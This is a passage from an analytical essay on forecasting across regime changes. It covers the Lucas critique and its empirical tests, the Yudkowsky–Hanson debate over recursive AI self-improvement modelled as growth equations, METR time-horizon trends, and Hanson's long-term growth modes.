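where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance, and θ stands for the numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, they changed x and kept θ. He replied that θ describes people's decisions, which depend on the rule behind the policy, so that θ changes when the rule does. In the simpler fitted equation from the example, the constant is really 5 + 0.5e, which is 6 when people expect 2 per cent inflation and 9 when they expect 8.

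The slope can change too. In his model of the Phillips curve, a seller sees the price of her own product go up and has to guess whether demand for it has risen or all prices are rising. She responds only to the part that she attributes to her own market, which is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general level. If the two are equal, she responds to half of the price change. If policy becomes erratic and surprises in the general level become three times as large, σ² is nine times as large and she responds to a tenth. Erratic policy therefore weakens even the temporary trade-off.

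Such errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit would raise business investment, assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But governments used such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to invest before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. He added that the ratio would probably be smaller if firms took more than a year to adjust.

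Lucas thought economists might be able to work out how people would respond to a new policy if the government announced it as a rule and people understood it. If the government instead made a series of unexplained decisions, he saw no way to calculate the response, either with the models available in 1976 or with any later ones.

### Looking for the critique in data

If the critique matters in practice, estimated relations should change when policies change. The econometricians Robert Engle and David Hendry worked on a way to test this, using a property called superexogeneity. An investigator first establishes that the way policy is set has changed, for instance that a central bank has begun to raise interest rates more sharply when inflation rises. She then tests whether the equation for people's behaviour changed as well. If it stayed the same, she can treat it as unaffected by that kind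 of policy change.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's essay and found "virtually no evidence" to substantiate the critique. They used the demand for money in Britain as an example where the critique did not hold. A statistical review of the literature, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), likewise found that support for the critique disappeared once models with doubtful specifications were discounted. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, many Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s had rejected it as a general principle with no relevance to practical modelling.

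These results are persuasive only if the tests would have detected a break. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) used a model economy in which the critique mattered and concluded that the superexogeneity test could not detect it in small samples.

In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) simulated an economy in which the central bank first responds weakly to inflation and then strongly, as many economists think the US Federal Reserve did around 1980. They ran 20,000 simulations, each with 82 quarters under the first policy and 61 under the second, about as many as researchers have for the real change. Although the policy change altered the relations, the standard test detected a break in the equations for output and inflation at most 10 per cent of the time.

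A test of this kind gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, so it correctly finds "no break" the other 95 per cent of the time. It also finds "no break" at least 90 per cent of the time when there was one. By Bayes' rule, a finding of "no break" therefore multiplies the odds of a break by about 0.95, which barely changes them.

The standard test often missed the break mainly because it assumes that random errors are equally large in both periods. In the simulations, the stronger policy also made the economy calmer, so the errors became smaller. When Lubik and Surico allowed for this difference, the test found the break about five times as often, though it still performed poorly for output. When they applied the corrected tests to actual US data, the earlier findings of stability no longer held.

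This is good evidence against reading much into the older results for output and inflation, but weaker evidence that the critique matters everywhere. Their simulated economy assumes forward-looking people from the start, and the correction helped less when they simulated a milder change of policy. Some policy changes may also be too small to change people's habits. A British equation for how much money people hold may still work after a change that makes an American equation for inflation fail, so a forecaster has to examine the particular equation she wants to use.

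### Parameters that were supposed to be stable

Economists responded to the critique by building models on "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and the available technology. These parameters are supposed to stay fixed when policy changes, so economists can work out what people would decide under each policy. In the example, they would replace u = 6 − 0.5p with the equation that includes e.

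But the 5 in that equation may change. Friedman emphasised that minimum wages, trade unions and information about vacancies all affect the natural rate. Lucas remarked that technological change shifts the relation between firms' inputs and their output, and that a random walk, a series that moves by unpredictable steps, probably describes these shifts well.

*Are 'Deep' Parameters Stable?* set out tests of whether models of optimising decisions remain more stable than other models when monetary policy changes. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer later reported that some forward-looking models were less stable than their backward-looking rivals. A model can include the right kind of causes and still describe them badly. The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust an equation that leaves out expectations, but it doesn't show that the equation an economist replaces it with is reliable.

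### Forecasting after a break

Hendry and his fellow econometrician Michael Clements studied why forecasts fail. They concluded that the usual cause is a shift in the average level of a series, and that other changes in a model's parameters harm forecasts much less.

In the example, suppose that inflation is two points above expectations one year and two points below the next, so that unemployment alternates between 4 and 6 per cent. If the slope weakens from 0.5 to 0.3, unemployment alternates between 4.4 and 5.6 per cent. The old equation's forecasts are then wrong by 0.4 points each year, but the errors cancel out over time. If the natural rate rises from 5 to 7 per cent instead, the forecasts are two points too low every year until someone corrects the equation.

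This is why a crude method can beat a causal model after a break. In month 32, after the rival bakery had opened, the owner's line gave a forecast of 264 loaves, and she sold about 158. If she had predicted that each month would match the one before, she would have been wrong by about 100 loaves in month 31 but by only one or two in month 32. That method uses no information about households or competitors, but it recovers because each forecast is based on the latest figure.

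Professional forecasters were already doing something similar when Lucas wrote. If an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant by the average error. Lucas credited this practice with making actual forecasts from the Wharton model, a large model of the US economy, more accurate than forecasts from its published equations. Forecasters also rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures going back to 1929 were available and should have helped if the economy's structure were fixed.

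Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott gave this practice a mathematical form, in which the parameters take a random step each period:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ₊₁

The best forecast then gives recent data the most weight. In their tests, such methods forecast well over short periods compared with fairly sophisticated models that kept θ fixed. But the steps accumulate, so the uncertainty about θ grows without limit as the forecast extends further ahead. Lucas concluded that a good record in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

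Adapting quickly also makes forecasts less accurate in calm periods. If a series varies randomly around a constant average, a forecaster who uses last month's value has twice the error variance of one who knows the average, because her forecast includes last month's random deviation. Using last month's value doesn't help predict a break either, so the baker who does this is as surprised in month 31 as the one who uses the line.

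### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The period after the pandemic provided another test of the Phillips curve. US consumer prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022 and by 3 per cent in the year to June 2023, yet unemployment was 3.6 per cent in both months. If people had expected 2 per cent inflation throughout, the equation in the example implies that unemployment would have risen by three percentage points. If their expectations had followed inflation up to 9 per cent, bringing it down would also have been expected to raise unemployment.

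Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, in work published in 2025, attributed most of the initial surge in inflation to shocks that raised prices directly, such as more expensive energy and food and shortages of particular goods. They found that tight labour markets contributed less at first but had more persistent effects. On their account, inflation could fall without a large rise in unemployment as the shortages eased. Their model includes the Phillips curve as one part, but they used it to explain the surge after it had happened. In early 2021, a forecaster with the same model would still have had to predict the shortages and the price of energy.

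## When the people or machines behind a trend think faster

The Lucas critique arose from cases in which people changed their decisions. Yudkowsky raised a related problem in "The Weak Inside View", an earlier post in his debate with Hanson, where he suggested that workers who think much faster might replace the people behind a trend. He thought it risky to extend a pattern in outputs past a change in their causes if the pattern doesn't describe those causes.

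His example was Moore's Law, by which he meant the whole family of trends in which computing power doubles about every 18 months. Human researchers produced every data point, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He argued that if minds a million times faster took over the research, it ought to speed up.

An inside view is a prediction based on the causes at work in a particular case, while an outside view is based on how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky called his inside view weak because it gave only a direction. He was willing to say "Things should speed up here", but not that the doubling time would halve. A commenter objected that nobody can refute a prediction that has no date. Yudkowsky agreed this was a problem, but he had no figures and did not want to pretend he did.

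He accepted short extrapolations. He wouldn't have bet against someone who extended Moore's Law from 2008 to 2015, because the engineers would still be human. He also wondered whether extrapolation or reasoning from causes had the better record when the two conflicted, but could not think of a historical case. The Phillips curve is one, and reasoning from causes did better there, at least about the direction of the change. But a single case, chosen when we already know how it ended, is weak evidence that one method is generally better.

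### Three readings of one curve

The record of Moore's Law fits all three readings Yudkowsky gave in "Underconstrained Abstractions", because calendar time, investment and researchers' effort all increased together.

The readings predict different things only if calendar time, investment or researchers' thinking increases without the others. Yudkowsky asked whether computing would have developed on the same timetable if the researchers themselves had spent the last fifty years running on the latest chips. If computing power depends on calendar time, the timetable would have been the same. If it depends on investment, the timetable would have depended on how much money the faster researchers attracted. If it depends on researchers' thinking, progress would have been much faster.

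A footnote in Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also raises the possibility that Intel, the chip manufacturer, adjusted its research spending to keep up with the pace the industry expected. If so, the curve would be smooth partly because Intel was aiming for it, even if the difficulty of the work varied a good deal.

### A speed that never varied

A single equation can express most of the dispute:

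dH/dt = r s^a H^(1 − b)

H is computing power and s is the speed at which researchers think, both set to 1 at the start. The factor r covers everything else, including the number of researchers. The exponent a is the return to speed. If a is 1, researchers who think twice as fast make progress twice as fast. If a is 0.5, they make progress about 41 per cent faster, perhaps because they spend much of their time waiting for experiments. The exponent b is the rate at which the problems get harder. If b is 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement. If b is 0.5, the same effort yields half the initial percentage improvement once computing power has quadrupled.

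While the researchers are human, s stays at 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. Analysts who think a is 0, 0.5 or 1 will therefore fit the same curve to the past data, and a longer or more accurate record of the same kind would not help them choose between these values.

Now suppose that the researchers are software and run on the chips they design, so that s = H. The growth rate becomes

(dH/dt) / H = r H^(a − b)

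There are three possible outcomes:

- if a is greater than b, growth keeps speeding up and H becomes infinite on a definite date;
- if a equals b, growth stays exponential;
- if a is less than b, growth slows down.

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's Law stayed on the same line even after a thousand-dollar computer was a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's Law going. He seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them, which means that a equals b in the equation. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a should equal b, though he did not treat the reply as Kurzweil's settled view because it was given on the spot.

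Yudkowsky argued that a is probably greater than b. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate is r/H^b, which stays constant only if b is 0. He therefore claimed that if difficulty increased regularly and by enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers should also have slowed down, and they had not.

But the number of researchers was not fixed. Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady growth required ever more research effort. If keeping a trend on course takes more and more people, b is greater than 0.

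Suppose that research effort doubles every 36 months and computing power every 18, and that twice the effort gives twice the progress. Effort then doubles each time computing power quadruples. For the growth rate to stay constant, H^b must also double when H quadruples, so b is 0.5. Growth would explode only if a were greater than 0.5. If effort had grown faster than computing power, b would be greater than 1, and growth would slow even if researchers turned all of their extra speed into progress.

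In 2008 Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility that investment had been growing faster than computing power, but in 2013 he wrote that Intel's computing power had the shorter doubling time. If the later statement is right, b is below 1. Records of effort can therefore give some idea of b, but not of a, as long as every researcher has a human brain.

### Infinity in 26 months or in 36

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) works through the simple case with the most explosive growth, in which a is 1 and b is 0. Engineers, customers and investors all run as software on the chips they produce, and robots speed up to match. Yudkowsky called this "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to illustrate how feedback changes a growth curve.

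The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in nine calendar months, and the third doubling takes four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … sums to 36, so computing power becomes infinite after 36 months.

The equation gives an earlier date. With a = 1 and b = 0 it becomes dH/dt = rH², which has the solution

H = 1 / (1 − rt)

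An 18-month doubling time at the start means that r is ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month. H becomes infinite at t = 1/r, which is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. The first doubling now takes 13 months, the second 6.5 and the third 3.25. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* includes both the 36-month sum and the differential equation but doesn't mention that they give different dates.

The two results differ by ten months because they rest on different assumptions about upgrades. In the step-by-step version, the researchers keep their old chips until new ones are twice as fast. In the continuous version, they benefit from each small improvement as soon as it is made. The historical record of Moore's Law cannot show which version is closer to the truth, because the engineers were humans whose thinking did not run on the chips they designed.

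The prediction of infinite growth depends on a similar assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord found that growth cannot reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time a feedback loop takes to go round once, quickly approaches zero. Suppose that 3 of the first 18 months go on building a factory and that faster thinking does not shorten them, while the other 15 months halve with each doubling of computing power. Successive doublings then take 18, 10.5, 6.75 and about 4.9 months, approaching three months. After 36 months, computing power is a little over eight times its starting level, compared with four times if human researchers had done the work. Growth eventually becomes six times as fast, which would be an enormous change, but it never reaches infinity.

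Yudkowsky also allowed for interruptions. He imagined that chips would stagnate from 2020 to 2030 if humans kept designing them. For researchers running on chips, the same gap would last ten years of their own time, but if they were already thinking 256 times as fast as people, only about two weeks would pass in the outside world.

### Faster workers and more workers

Hanson did not accept that growth models needed a separate term for thinking speed. The simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. He thought a model with only one number for labour should use this combined quantity, because using speed alone would assume that everything else stayed fixed.

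Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many people do not achieve as much as the original group would in a hundred times as many years, as software managers know well. Scientists build on the best ideas of the previous generation, and extra people cannot shorten that sequence much. He added that anyone with chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers faster, run more of them, or do some of both. They would choose whatever worked best, so they would gain at least as much as from a hundredfold increase in speed.

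A commenter defended Hanson's approach by arguing that most of the economy works in parallel. The Apollo programme employed hundreds of thousands of people at once, and a society that wants to cure many diseases can have separate groups work on each. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in the research sector. He added that he had never denied that productivity could "go through the roof" in a model built from well-vetted abstractions.

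The choice also affects what we can learn from the past. If speed and numbers are interchangeable, as in Hanson's single quantity of labour, we can estimate a from the effect of adding researchers, because their number has varied a great deal. That would solve the problem of the missing variation in speed. But we cannot use human data to test the key assumption that a researcher who thinks twice as fast is worth the same as two researchers. If Yudkowsky was right about serial work, an estimate of a based on headcount would be too low.

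### Engineers who already used computers

Another objection was that chip designers had been getting faster all along, because they used computers. A commenter on "The Weak Inside View" argued that each generation of chips needed more machine help just to keep the doubling time the same, since the easy improvements had already been made. He admitted that this was "an explanation in hindsight" that nobody had thought of in advance. But he preferred to extrapolate the past trend, because companies that had planned on progress faster or slower than Moore's Law had got into trouble.

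Yudkowsky answered by following the graph to the point where a thousand dollars bought a billion times human computing power. By then, he reasoned, minds could run at least a million times faster than people. The next ten years would contain ten million years of thought, yet the graph showed chips becoming only a hundred times faster in that time. The commenter agreed that the extrapolation became shakier with distance, but he did not think any other method became more reliable. Neither man saw a systematic way to settle the matter.

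If computers made engineers faster, s was not quite constant. That variation barely helps us estimate a, because the tools improved in step with the chips while the work got harder. The record shows only the net effect of any benefit from the tools and the rising difficulty of the work.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes separating them by suddenly changing one quantity and seeing how the growth rate responds. Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend who wants to become rich through compound interest. If the friend buys a single bond and spends the interest, he gets a small fixed addition to his income. If he instead invests half of any money he receives, he has a strong feedback loop, because an unexpected $10,000 raises his earnings for years and the higher earnings lead to further investment.

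Yudkowsky imagined how Moore's Law would change if Intel's engineers had computers from 1998, or computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the designs. He guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or to 17 with the newer ones. If the engineers themselves were running on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast.

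A commenter who had worked at Intel thought the guess was wrong. He wrote that designers had to simulate the physics of a chip to find the slow paths through it, and that better simulations let them work with smaller margins. They could not simply replace a fast processor with many slow ones, because software that divides such work well is hard to write. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Manufacturing would still limit how many transistors fitted on a chip, and he cautiously assumed that more computing would not help with that. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how much Intel relied on such simulations.

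Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's Law would slow down now that single-processor speeds had stopped rising. The former Intel engineer answered that the effect was indirect and hard to work out with confidence. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by 2013 single-processor speeds had been off their trend since 2004, but transistor density was still on track. This is only mild evidence that transistor density did not depend closely on single-processor speed, because total computing power kept growing and chip makers could have compensated by spending more.

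### Hanson's hockey sticks

Yudkowsky had concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or take off, because growth at a pace comfortable for humans requires a narrow range of conditions. Similarly, a and b in the equation would almost never be exactly equal if each could take any value.

Hanson responded with "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", which refers to business forecasts in which sales stay low for a while and then shoot up. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. Investors would lose most of a million dollars if growth was slow, but would soon make billions if it was fast. The company concludes that it is an excellent investment even if the chance of fast growth is one in a thousand.

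A one-in-a-thousand chance of five billion dollars is indeed worth five million, but Hanson objected that the company has no grounds for assuming even that small a chance. Explosive growth may occur in half of the possible models, but very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. He added that few nations or species grow a thousandfold, although their dynamics are complicated enough to allow it. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Beware Hockey Stick Plans*, dates the post to 4 December 2008 and summarizes its lesson as a suspicion that such reasoning usually contains a mistake.

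Hanson also denied that feedback was special. Larger populations contain more inventors, cheaper transport lets firms serve bigger markets, and cheaper information storage lets them study more of their own business. Each kind of growth makes other kinds easier, and growth theorists had dealt with such loops for years without predicting that each would cause an explosion. When Yudkowsky set out his equation the next day, Hanson objected that it left out items usually included in even the simplest standard models. Yudkowsky replied that feedback does not always speed growth up, and that it slows growth when returns are poor enough.

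Hanson is right that a forecaster cannot turn the share of possible equations that explode into a probability. His alternative, counting how often real things have exploded, is better evidence about business plans than about minds that run on the products they make, because none of the companies, nations or species in his count had workers whose thinking sped up a thousandfold. The history of world population is a warning for both sides. Feedback from population size to growth seems to have worked for centuries, in line with Yudkowsky's argument, but then it stopped for a reason that the 1960 equation did not include.

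### A bend that appears afterwards

By 2026 researchers could look for such feedback in AI itself. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, revised one of the main measures of their progress. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR's original analysis, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and raised the possibility that growth had sped up in 2024. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that suggestion rested on six data points. The revision of January 2026 enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and produced these doubling times:

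| Start of the period | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting date. Extending the rate from the earliest date for two years gives about 13-fold growth in horizons, while extending the rate from the latest gives about 300-fold. METR gives an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

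Part of the difference between the columns comes from the change in test tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an older system from OpenAI, fell by 57 and 35 per cent, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, though the systems had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

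The bend also appears with the old tasks, so the revision did not create it. A break in a trend becomes visible only when there are data on both sides of it. If the doubling time fell overnight from 196 days to 89, the horizon six months later would be only about 2.2 times as long as the old trend implies. METR's upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times its central estimate, so a single result six months after the change could still be consistent with the old trend. Results from several models would reveal the change sooner, but still after it had happened.

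An analyst who chooses the date of a bend after seeing the curve also has many chances to find one, like the analyst who tries many models on a past crisis. If she tests ten dates with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm at each, and the tests are independent, the overall risk is about 40 per cent. Tests on neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true risk is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Even if the bend is real and she has dated it correctly, she still doesn't know whether information available beforehand pointed to it.

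We also can't tell from a bend what caused it. *METR Time Horizons* links the fast pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing, presumably because it can then grow no faster than the total. Other inputs were also increasing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. These increases in r, in the equation, could bend the curve upwards even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

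*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement much as epidemiologists model an infection. Its reproduction number is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research becomes harder, and improvements build on one another if the number is above 1. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. The shape of the capability curve is therefore a poor guide to whether the number is above 1.

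### Estimating the feedback

AI companies have information that outsiders lack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company is handing a growing share of its development work to AI systems, and that this speeds the work up. It adds that no system can yet design its successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable. If Anthropic is right about its own work, a is greater than 0 for this kind of help, but not necessarily greater than b.

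Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out using a model in which algorithmic efficiency replaces computing power. Efficiency rises when developers can reach the same capability with less computing. In the basic version of the model, progress feeds back in two ways. Existing efficiency makes the next improvement easier or harder, and more capable AI helps with the research. Growth keeps accelerating on its own if the two effects add up to more than 1. In this report's notation, the first effect is 1 − b and the second is a, so the condition is again that a is greater than b.

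Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They estimated that growth would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A rough calculation from reported gains in engineers' output put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision. On these figures the feedback was too weak in 2026, but the researchers saw signs that it was getting stronger and did not rule out its crossing the threshold soon.

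Feedback below the threshold can still speed up growth. The two percentages imply that a is roughly 0.6 of b. If a stays at that level and other research inputs keep growing steadily, growth in the equation eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the rate it would have without AI's help. A curve could therefore bend sharply upwards because of AI and then settle into faster but steady growth, without an explosion.

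The estimate is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing used for experiments into one quantity of research effort, so that records of human research can help to predict the effect of AI research. Hanson treated labour in a similar way, and both methods have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing the companies use to run AI researchers. Estimates of how fast the efficiency of the whole training process improves range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

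METR (2026) also published a note in which two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the most uncertain link to be how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms (a). They also say that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback at all, growth faster than exponential, or development without humans. Hanson complained of much the same confusion in 2008.

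The condition may hold only for a while. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Eliminating it would cut the total only to 50, so progress stalls unless AI can improve the first step as well. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary episodes growth spurts. AI might also become much better at research on algorithms without becoming much better at other work, in which case the wider economy would hardly change.

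Others disagree about how much such obstacles matter. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by a sceptic, predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect, because adding agents and computing power leads to more repetition and waste. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated full automation of software research together with 5 per cent automation elsewhere in the economy, and growth became infinite within six years. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. But the simulation assumes fully automated software research from the start, which is much of what the sceptic doubts.

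AI researchers at least differ from one version to the next, as human brains never did. A company could randomly assign its teams to use either the newest model or the previous one, then compare their progress. This would be a practical version of Yudkowsky's experiment with computers from 1998 and 2018, and it would separate the effect of AI from the effects of growth in money, staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for information that is easier to provide, including figures on how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces.

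## Forecasting the next transition from earlier ones

Data from a single regime give little information about the change that ends it. Hanson tried to get round this by treating the regime changes themselves as data. If earlier changes had something in common, such as how much faster growth became each time, a forecaster could expect the next change to share it, even without knowing what would cause that change. Using this method, Hanson expected that within about a century the world economy would start doubling at intervals of between a week and a month.

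### Hanson's growth modes

The method appears in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times in 2000). He started from economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the market value of all goods and services. De Long had derived the older figures from population estimates, since most people lived close to subsistence and output per head changed little. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points.

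He described history as a series of growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. A new mode begins as a small part of the old economy, and total growth speeds up only as that part becomes large. To join an old mode x to a new mode y, he used

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the result is the sum of the two modes. A higher a makes the switch to the faster mode more sudden, and a value close to 0 makes it very gradual.

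With three modes, the average error was 1.7 per cent. A simple sum needed four modes to do about as well. The best hyperbola, the type of curve in the 1960 population equation, had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson preferred the version with three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
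| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | over 9.2 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson found that transition to be very gradual. Growth had been rising for centuries, but the new mode would not overtake the old one until 2020. The gradual transition also explains why the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, rather than every 6.3.

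The first row describes the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson included it because he thought an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. He acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with world product.

To forecast the speed of the next mode, he divided 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups and got doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In one illustration, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

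The date of the next transition was harder to forecast. Hanson first assumed that the industrial mode would multiply world product by as much as an earlier mode had. Industry had already multiplied it by more than hunting or farming had, so using those modes put the transition in the past, in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth put it in 2072. He then counted doublings in a different way, which gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

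In the May 2000 revision of his paper, Hanson wrote that anyone who accepted the model and expected the next transition to resemble the earlier ones would find a dramatic change within a century "hard to escape". The abstract of the December version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), is more cautious and says the record "weakly suggests" such a change.

### A forecaster in 1700

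One way to test the method is to apply it as of 1700, without data from the industrial transition. A forecaster would then have only the earlier transition to go on, when farming replaced hunting and growth became 246 times as fast. If the next transition sped up growth by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from farming's 909 years to 3.7 years. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings, and farming had lasted about 7.2 by 1700. If farming also lasted for 8.9, it would have 1.7 doublings left, or about 1,500 years.

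If she uses the change from brain growth to hunting instead, the next doubling time is 6.0 years, but the transition moves to about AD 9700. The table gives the same calculations for both versions of the model.

| Version | Basis of the forecast | Next doubling time | Next mode dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three modes | Hunting and farming | 3.7 years | about 3240 |
| Three modes | Brain growth and hunting | 6.0 years | about 9690 |
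| Three modes | Hanson's fit to data up to 2000 | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Four modes | Hunting and farming | 3.2 years | about 2780 |
| Four modes | Brain growth and hunting | 5.8 years | about 9060 |
| Four modes | Hanson's fit to data up to 2000 | 58 years, then 15 | 1730, then 1903 |

In the three-mode version, the forecast of speed looks very good, but the 6.3-year doubling time is an estimate of where growth is heading. The world economy has never grown that fast. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. In the four-mode version, the next mode's doubling time was 58 years, at least ten times longer than forecast. The method passes or fails this test of speed depending on which of two almost equally good fits we use.

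The dates are wrong in both versions, by centuries at best, and they are very sensitive to the estimates behind them. In the four-mode version, farming has a doubling time of 860 years. A doubling time of 740 years would have made the forecast exactly right, so an error of 14 per cent in one estimate moves the date by about a thousand years. A true refit would use only data up to 1700, and it might well give farming a shorter doubling time, because growth had already begun to rise. The forecast could then have come closer to the right date, but the forecaster would have had no way to know that.

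Hanson ran his own test with data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition in 2060. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. However, the industrial mode was well under way by 1900, so this tested whether the mode would continue and gives no evidence that anyone could have predicted its arrival.

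The preferred version overpredicts growth in the years after he wrote. His equation implies that world product would grow about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but actual growth was only twofold. Part of the gap comes from De Long's figures, which include an extra allowance for improvements in the quality and variety of goods. Extending that allowance to 2019 would raise actual growth to about 2.3-fold, still below the prediction.

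### What two or three cases can establish

The three forecasts of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks are close together, and Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise", but three similar numbers can still leave a wide range for the fourth.

If the speed-ups, measured in doublings, are independent draws from a single bell curve, the three past values (7.3, 7.9 and 7.2) give a 95 per cent prediction range of about 5.6 to 9.3 for the next one. That range corresponds to a next doubling time of between three and a half days and seven weeks.

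If we leave out brain growth, only two speed-ups remain. The range then runs from slightly below zero to about 15 doublings, so the next doubling time could be anything from an hour and a half to seven years. Seven years is slightly slower than the industrial mode, so two cases don't even establish that the next mode would be faster. Most of the precision in the forecast comes from including animal brains. Without them, our forecaster in 1700 would have had only one speed-up, and one case gives no indication of how much speed-ups vary.

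These ranges also apply only if there is another transition. Hanson made his forecast conditional on this, and he allowed that the economy might be approaching fundamental limits. We can't estimate how likely another transition is from his cases, because they are all transitions that happened.

Choosing which events to count can make the method look much better. In 1947 François Meyer picked four upswings in human history, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40 per cent as long as the one before. Extending the pattern from the first three dates gives a forecast of about 1790 for the fourth, only 40 years late. This is far more accurate than Hanson's method, but Meyer was looking for a law of acceleration and already knew about the Industrial Revolution when he picked the dates. His pattern puts the next upswing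 at around 2010.

### The dispute over the reference class

Hanson's method requires a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's choice of cases in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, another post in their 2008 debate. He thought using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Putting events in one category is already a claim that we can use some of them to predict the others.

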